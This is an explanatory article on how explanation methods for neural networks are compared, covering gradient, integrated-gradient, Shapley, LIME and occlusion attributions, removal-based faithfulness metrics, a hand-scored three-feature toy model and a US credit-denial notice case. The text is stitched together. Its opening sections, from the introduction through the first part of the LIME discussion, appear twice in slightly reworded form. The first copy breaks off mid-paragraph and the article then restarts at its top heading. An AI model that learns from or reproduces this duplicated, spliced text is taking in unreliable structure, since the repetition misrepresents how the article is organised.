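# Comparing explanation methods for neural networks: criteria, benchmarks and human judgement

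## Explanation methods and why they need to be compared

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. The account can be a heatmap over a photograph, a list of weighted words, a sentence of English or a diagram of the model's internal parts. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, most of them for neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can work out just by looking at the numbers inside them. The methods often give conflicting results. Two methods may identify different features as important for the same output of the same model, and a doctor or loan officer who wants to act on the explanation then needs a reason to prefer one. This need has led to a literature on comparing explanation methods, which has its own formulas, benchmarks and disputes.

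### Networks, scores and activations

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the common kind as

f(x) = Wₘ φ( … φ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + bₘ

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the fields of a loan application. Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to every number. The usual choice for φ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each layer applies its weights and offsets, then φ. Training means running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

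An image classifier outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A language model outputs a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities, but many explanation methods work on the raw score (the "logit"). A probability can rise merely because the scores of rival classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score to make its pictures of what a network had learned.

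Internal activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They found second-layer activations that increased for corners and edges, fourth-layer ones that increased for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer ones that increased for whole objects such as keyboards.

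### The methods

Most of the methods in the comparison literature produce attributions, which give each input feature one number for its importance to one output. The simplest is the **gradient**, the rate at which the output score changes when a feature changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues computed it for every pixel and displayed the magnitudes as a map. **Gradient times input** multiplies each rate by the feature's actual value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order (straight-line) approximation of how much the score would change if the feature went to zero.

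Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many small grids of activations. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still cover both gradient maps and Grad-CAM.

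**Integrated gradients** starts from a replacement value x′ for every feature (a black image, for instance) and moves in a straight line to the real input x, collecting gradients on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness.

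Other methods need no gradients. **Occlusion** covers part of the input and records how far the score drops. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which switches off random sets of words or image patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. LIME uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

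**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model's output, the method treats the input features as players and adds them one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in output when that feature enters, averaged over all possible orders of entry. Versions of the method differ in what replaces a feature that has not entered yet. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the name SHAP to a version that averages the model's output over the values a missing feature might take, given the features already present. A simpler version uses one fixed replacement value.

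The remaining methods do not score input features. A **counterfactual example** is a slightly altered input that gets a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have lent at £45,000. **Concept explanations** test whether a concept people can name, such as stripes, matters to a class. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal activations. The classifier gave them a "striped" direction. The concept's score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the network's zebra score rises when the activations move a little in that direction.

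Language models have drawn attention to methods that examine only a model's internals. A single unit in such a model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that converts the model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. According to the primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the nonzero features often match one idea each, such as "Arabic text". A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed that SAE features could help researchers map circuits. A language model can also give **explanations in words**. It can describe what an SAE feature represents after reading texts that activate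 it and texts that do not, or it can write out a reason for its own answer.

### One model, two rankings

A model with three features is enough to make these methods disagree. Let

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃

with the input (1, 1, 1), where f = 1.2, and with zero as the replacement value. The first term saturates: once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, more of either adds nothing. It is like a door with two bells, either of which is enough to bring someone. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used such a network to show where gradients and occlusion fall short.

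The first method is gradient times input. At (1, 1, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the bend, so a tiny change in x₁ or x₂ does not change f. The gradient is (0, 0, 0.2), and gradient times input is also (0, 0, 0.2) because each input is 1.

Occlusion scores each input by setting it to zero, leaving the others unchanged, and measuring how much f drops. Setting x₁ to zero gives f = min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.2, the same as before, so x₁ scores 0. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 0. Setting x₃ to zero gives f = 1, a drop of 0.2, so x₃ scores 0.2.

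Integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this line x₁ + x₂ = 2α, so the gradient for x₁ is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The integral is 0.5, and since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is also 0.5. The same holds for x₂. The gradient for x₃ is 0.2 along the whole line.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can enter, and three features have six such orders. x₁ raises the output by 1 in the three orders where it comes before x₂. It adds nothing in the other three, because x₂ has already raised the output, so its average is 0.5. x₂ also gets 0.5 by symmetry, and x₃ gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every order.

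| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The third feature is the most important one in the top two rows and the least important in the bottom two. Neither ranking is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Gradient times input and occlusion measure the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and here only x₃ has such an effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide among the features the whole 1.2 by which the output exceeds its value at zero, and most of that comes from x₁ and x₂ together. An applicant who can change a single entry on a form wants the first kind of answer. An auditor who asks what the score is based on would be badly misled by it, because it assigns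 nothing to the two features that supply 1.0 of the 1.2.

LIME can land on either side. Fit its weighted sum to all eight on/off combinations, and let each combination count q times less for every feature switched off, with q between 0 and 1. (LIME's own weighting takes this form when it measures distance in the ordinary straight-line way.)

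## Explanation methods and why they need to be compared

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. The account can be a heatmap over a photograph, a list of weighted words, a sentence of English or a diagram of the model's internal parts. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, most of them for neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can work out just by looking at the numbers inside them. Different methods applied to the same output of the same model often disagree about which features were important, so a doctor or loan officer who wants to act on an explanation needs some reason to prefer one. Researchers have therefore proposed formulas and benchmarks for comparing explanation methods, but they disagree about how to make the comparison.

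### Networks, scores and activations

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the common kind as

f(x) = Wₘ φ( … φ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + bₘ

Here x is the input as a list of numbers (such as pixel brightnesses or the entries in a loan application), each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to every number. φ is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each layer multiplies its input by the weights, adds the offsets and applies φ. Training means running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors.

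An image classifier computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A language model computes a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities, but many explanation methods use the raw score (the "logit"). A probability can rise just because the scores of rival classes fall, which is why *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score for its pictures of what a network had learned.

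The numbers that the layers pass to one another are called internal activations. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined them in a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. Some activations in the second layer increased in response to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

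### The methods

Most methods in the comparison literature produce attributions, which give each input feature a number for its importance to one output. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes when a feature changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient for every pixel and drew the magnitudes as a map. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's actual value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order (linear) approximation of how much the score would change if the feature went to zero.

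Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) is meant to reduce this by averaging about 50 gradient maps, each computed after adding random noise to the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many small grids of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks used in the paper. Textbooks still cover gradient maps and Grad-CAM, for example *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

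Integrated gradients starts from a replacement value x′ for every feature (a black image, for instance) and moves in a straight line to the real input x, collecting gradients on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness.

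Other methods need no gradients. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how far the score drops. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's prediction became "tennis ball". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random sets of words or image patches and runs the model on each altered copy. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

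Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Versions differ in how they fill in features that have not been added yet. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the name SHAP for a version that averages the model's output over the values the missing features might take, given the features already present. A simpler version replaces each missing feature with a fixed value.

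The remaining methods, counterfactual examples and concept explanations, do not score input features. A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that gets a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Concept explanations test whether an idea that people have a word for, such as stripes, matters to a class. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate a network's internal activations for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures, which gave them a "striped" direction. Their measure is the fraction of zebra pictures whose zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.

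Some methods, mostly for language models, examine only the model's internals. A single unit in such a model tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list. According to the primer by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the features often match one idea each, such as "Arabic text". A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed that SAE features could help researchers map circuits. Other explanations are written in words. A language model can describe what an SAE feature represents after reading texts that do and do not activate it, or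 it can write a reason for its own answer.

### One model, two rankings

Three features are enough to make these methods disagree. Let

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃

with the input (1, 1, 1), where f = 1.2, and with zero as the replacement value. The first term saturates: once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, more of either adds nothing. It is like a door with two bells, either of which is enough to bring someone. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used such a network to show where gradients and occlusion fall short.

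At (1, 1, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the bend, so a tiny change in x₁ or x₂ does not change f. The gradient is (0, 0, 0.2), and since every input is 1, gradient times input gives the same values.

Occlusion scores each input by how much f drops when that input alone is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero gives f = min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.2, the same as before, so x₁ scores 0, and so does x₂. Setting x₃ to zero gives f = 1, so x₃ scores 0.2.

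Integrated gradients follows the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this line x₁ + x₂ = 2α, so the gradient for x₁ is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The integral of this gradient is 0.5, and because x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is also 0.5. The same holds for x₂. The gradient for x₃ is 0.2 along the whole line.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added, and three features have six orders. In three of them, x₁ comes before x₂ and raises the output by 1. In the other three, x₂ has already raised it, so x₁ adds nothing and its average is 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 0.5, and x₃ gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every order.

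| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The third feature is the most important in the top two rows and the least important in the bottom two, although all four results are correct. Gradient times input and occlusion measure the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and by that measure only x₃ matters here. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the full 1.2 by which the output exceeds its value at zero, and most of that comes from x₁ and x₂ together. An applicant who can change a single entry on a form wants the first kind of answer. The same answer would badly mislead an auditor who asks what the score is based on, because it gives no credit to x₁ and x₂, which supply 1.0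 of the 1.2.

LIME can give either ranking. Suppose it fits its weighted sum to all eight on/off combinations, and multiplies a combination's weight by some q between 0 and 1 for each feature switched off. (LIME's own weighting has this form here if it uses Euclidean distance.) The attributions are then q/(1 + q) each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.2 for x₃. These are close to the Shapley attributions when q is near 1 and to the occlusion attributions when q is near 0, and the ranking flips at q = 0.25. The top feature therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user chooses.

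The pairing in the table is also specific to this model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again starting from zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Occlusion would give each feature the full 1, since removing either brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one of the first two results is "somewhat subjective".

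### Why accuracy cannot settle it

Researchers normally compare two classifiers by running both on labelled data that neither saw in training and counting the correct predictions. They cannot compare explanations this way because there are no labels for the correct explanation. A photograph may be labelled as showing a dog, but nobody has labelled the network's reason for scoring it as a dog. Studying the photograph more closely would not supply that reason, because it is a fact about the network.

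A model's accuracy doesn't show which features it relies on either. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% right on held-out posts. LIME's explanation showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was a strong predictor in this dataset but useless outside it. A classifier that had learned something about religion might have scored the same 94%.

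One could ask people to draw a box around the object in each picture and check how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this but noted that the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction. Their map for a cabbage butterfly also marked the leaf under it, which could mean that the map was wrong or that the network was using the leaf. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model, or either of these from the side effects of altering the input. The speckle in gradient maps could likewise come from the method or the network. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that it might accurately show a network that relies on scattered pixels. They had no ground truth to score against, so they judged SmoothGrad by looking at 200 images.

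One approach is to require that a method satisfy certain axioms. The "sensitivity" axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving from a baseline of x = 0 to an input of x = 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Another axiom requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if they are implemented differently.

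Axioms rule out some methods but don't identify a single best one. Wang and colleagues point out that a model gives one prediction, while an attribution has one unknown per feature. Completeness fixes only the sum of these unknowns, so in the three-feature model (1.2, 0, 0) would satisfy it as well as (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed. That seems right about the scores of 0 and 0.5 for x₁. But a method that gave x₃ a score of 0.7 would be wrong on either reading of the question, and a good test should be able to detect the error.

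### What a test can measure

People want explanations to be faithful, plausible and useful, but the newsgroup classifier shows that an explanation can have one of these qualities without another. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, so a faithful explanation of this classifier has to mention "Posting". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, and a list of religious words would be more convincing. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps someone with a task, such as noticing that the classifier is unfit for use and repairing it.

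*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard division of tests of explanation methods, which sorts them by how closely they resemble real use.

- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation, which makes them cheap. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or formula in question, and perhaps also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical.
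- Human-grounded tests put people, often without special training, in front of a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Application-grounded tests use the real task and the people who do it, for instance doctors making diagnoses. Here the explanation has to beat a demanding baseline, namely how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same job.

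The easier tests stand in for the more demanding ones, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed finding out which formulas are good proxies for which real uses as an open problem. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, but acknowledged that filling it would take a lot of work, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods in natural language processing, found that researchers in that field rarely ran application-grounded tests, because such tests take a long time and each is specific to one application.

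## Measuring faithfulness by removing inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, with its plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case.

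This definition doesn't include a way to score faithfulness, and human judges can't supply the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also found that researchers had no consistent formal definition, and that papers tended to treat faithfulness as all-or-nothing and then refute a method with a single counterexample. Such a counterexample almost always exists because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called for measures that allow degrees of faithfulness.

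If a feature is important to an output, removing it should change that output. The usual way to get a graded measure of faithfulness is therefore to remove features that an explanation ranks as important, run the model again and record the change, which is called a removal test. Choosing a value to replace a removed feature is difficult, and the worked examples below use zero.

### The formulas

Let f(all) be the model's score on the full input for the class it predicts from that input, f(all but S) its score for the same class after removing a set S of features, and f(only S) its score for that class when only S remains. Sₖ is the set of the k features that the explanation ranks highest.

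In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two metrics for heatmaps over images. The deletion metric removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's score after each step. The insertion metric starts from an image without usable detail and adds the pixels back in the same order.

deletion = area under f(all), f(all but S₁), f(all but S₂), … , f(none)

insertion = area under f(none), f(only S₁), f(only S₂), … , f(all)

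A good explanation has a low deletion area, because the score collapses early, and a high insertion area, because the score recovers early.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, uses two metrics that are applied to one set of words at a time.

comprehensiveness = f(all) − f(all but S)

sufficiency = f(all) − f(only S)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model lost confidence without the words in S. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the model stayed about as confident with only those words. If an explanation scores every word, S is the top k words. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. They also use an averaged version, which is the mean of the metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

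These four metrics depend only on which features come first. Two others use the attribution values themselves. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, starts with a random perturbation I, which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. With Φ for the attribution,

infidelity = average over I of ( I₁Φ₁ + … + IₙΦₙ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

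The sum in front is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the change that actually happens. Zero is a perfect score and lower is better. Whoever runs the test chooses the distribution of I. (Φ is a rate per unit of input here, like a gradient. When every input is 1 and a perturbation sets some of them to zero, the rate and the ordinary attribution are the same number.)

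*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) introduced faithfulness correlation. The tester fixes a subset size, draws random subsets S of that size, and computes two numbers for each.

faithfulness correlation = correlation, across subsets S, between the sum of Φᵢ over S and f(all) − f(all but S)

Faithfulness correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Unlike infidelity, it doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying every attribution value by ten leaves the score unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because a sample leaves out most of the possible subsets of inputs.

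### Scoring the three-feature model

The model from the previous section, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), is small enough to score by hand. Gradient times input and occlusion both gave the attribution (0, 0, 0.2), which ranks x₃ first and leaves x₁ and x₂ tied. The resulting removal order is x₃, x₁, x₂ (order A). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which leads to the removal order x₁, x₂, x₃ (order B).

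Removing the top feature of order A, x₃, lowers the output from 1.2 to 1.0, so A's comprehensiveness is 0.2. Removing the top feature of order B, x₁, leaves the output unchanged because x₂ keeps the first term at 1, so B's comprehensiveness is 0. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so A ranks first on this measure. Sufficiency is the loss in output when only the top feature is kept. With x₃ alone the output is 0.2, a loss of 1.0, and with x₁ alone it is 1.0, a loss of 0.2. Lower sufficiency is better, so B ranks first on this measure.

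The deletion curve for A is 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0. With straight lines between the points and a width of one unit per removal, the area under the curve is 2.6. The curve for B is 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0 and its area is 2.0, so B again scores better. The table adds the remaining metrics, some of which use the attribution values that produced each order.

| Metric | Good score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
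| Comprehensiveness, top feature | high | 0.2 | 0 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | high | 0.2 | 1.0 | B |
| Sufficiency, top feature | low | 1.0 | 0.2 | B |
| Sufficiency, top two | low | 0 | 0.2 | A |
| Deletion area | low | 2.6 | 2.0 | B |
| Insertion area | high | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at random | low | 0 | 0.17 | A |
| Infidelity, removing all three | low | 1.0 | 0 | B |
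| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of one | high | 1 | −1 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of two | high | −1 | 1 | B |

The most striking contrast is between the bottom two rows, which come from the same formula with one setting changed. The attribution with a perfect score in one row has the worst possible score in the other, and vice versa.

All of these reversals occur because x₁ and x₂ can substitute for each other. Removing either one alone has no effect, while removing both causes a drop of 1.0. Keeping just one has the same effect as keeping both. This violates the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg list but do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. If the model simply added up its features, removing a given feature would have the same effect whatever else was missing, and every metric in the table would rank the same explanation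 first.

Averaging over set sizes, as DeYoung and colleagues do, removes one of the conflicts. Over the top one and top two features, A averages 0.2 for comprehensiveness and 0.5 for sufficiency, while B averages 0.5 and 0.2, so B wins on both measures. But this result depends on giving the larger set the same weight as the single feature, and an applicant who can change only one entry on a form has no use for the larger set.

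Yeh and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If it sets one feature to zero, the best attribution is occlusion, and if it sets random subsets of features to zero, weighted in a particular way, the best attribution is Shapley values. If the perturbation always replaces the whole input, any attribution that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score. They present this result as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones, and it serves both purposes. It also means that the choice of perturbation largely determines which method scores best.

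Some metrics also have a plainer fault, since an error in the explanation can improve their scores. Suppose a faulty method returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), although x₃ only ever adds 0.2. Feature x₃ now ranks first, so comprehensiveness for the top feature improves from 0 to 0.2, and faithfulness correlation for single features improves from −1 to 1. Infidelity with single removals gets worse, from 0.17 to 0.25, as it should.

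### Reversals on trained networks

The toy model shows only that reversals are possible, but they also occur in trained text classifiers. DeYoung and colleagues published scores for these classifiers on all seven of their datasets, using the averaged metrics. They compared gradients with attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the network draws on each word when it combines them. Gradients had better comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency in five, by small margins of 0.009 to 0.015. LIME had the best score on both metrics in six of the seven, so the metrics differed mainly on which method came second.

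Deletion and insertion have a similar problem on images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, because a spread-out map brings in more of the secondary evidence early. Varying the coarseness of a single method's maps on 1,000 photographs moved the two scores in opposite directions. The paper uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion while RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the model's score for each masked image, leads on insertion. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to a real image. That argument is reasonable, but the preference deserves some suspicion because the paper's own method leads on deletion.

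### Whether the use can settle the choice

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define these reversals in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, the metrics rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another.

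The proof is a single example, a model with four on/off features that scores 20 when all are on. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single removals, and the other two metrics use the top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
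| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions scores best on one metric. The model is fairly well behaved, since switching a feature on never lowers its score. But the definition requires only one example, so the proof doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues describe any metric of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results into one number. Infidelity takes its altered inputs from the perturbation distribution, measures the squared gap between predicted and actual change for each, and averages the results. Comprehensiveness compares the original input with a single altered input and measures the drop in score. Its averaged version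 also measures the drop in score and differs only in the set of altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the published version does.

From this they argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but only a definite statement can be checked for accuracy, and a set of highlighted words is not one. The highlighting can mean that the output depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. On this view, the two metrics measure different things, and the choice between them has to depend on what people will use the explanation for.

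The three-feature model fits this account well. A and B answer different questions, and the metrics divide according to which question they test. The account also helps with the faulty 0.7. If users read an attribution as a set of amounts, a metric based only on order cannot check what they rely on, so they can rule that metric out. The claim that all these metrics share one standard of accuracy is weaker. The framework includes only metrics that compare a model's outputs, so their agreement is partly built in. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to match the network's internal computation would reject all eight metrics, and Shanklin and colleagues mention this rival view themselves.

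Their test case is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, stating the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the rule effectively requires faithfulness. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate such notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features, and lists the groups with the largest shares.

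Shanklin and colleagues begin by arguing for a reference profile close to the approval threshold, whereas the bank's illustration used one at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. They reason that the notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short of qualifying, and that one of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The argument from the notice's purpose is persuasive, but the legal argument is less so, because the other example method uses the average of all applicants and the text says that no particular method is required.

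Knowing how the explanation will be used narrowed one choice but doesn't settle the other, which is how to score features that act together, even with a statute, an official commentary and a stated purpose. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would take off the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it. This seems to favour scoring each factor by what happens when it alone changes. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, changing only one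 has no effect and the notice mentions neither, which is the two-bell problem again. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the notice's purposes support both approaches, and they offer no rule to replace the Shapley ranking. They also leave the other two parts of the metric, the judging and the combining, for future work.

### The search for a single best answer

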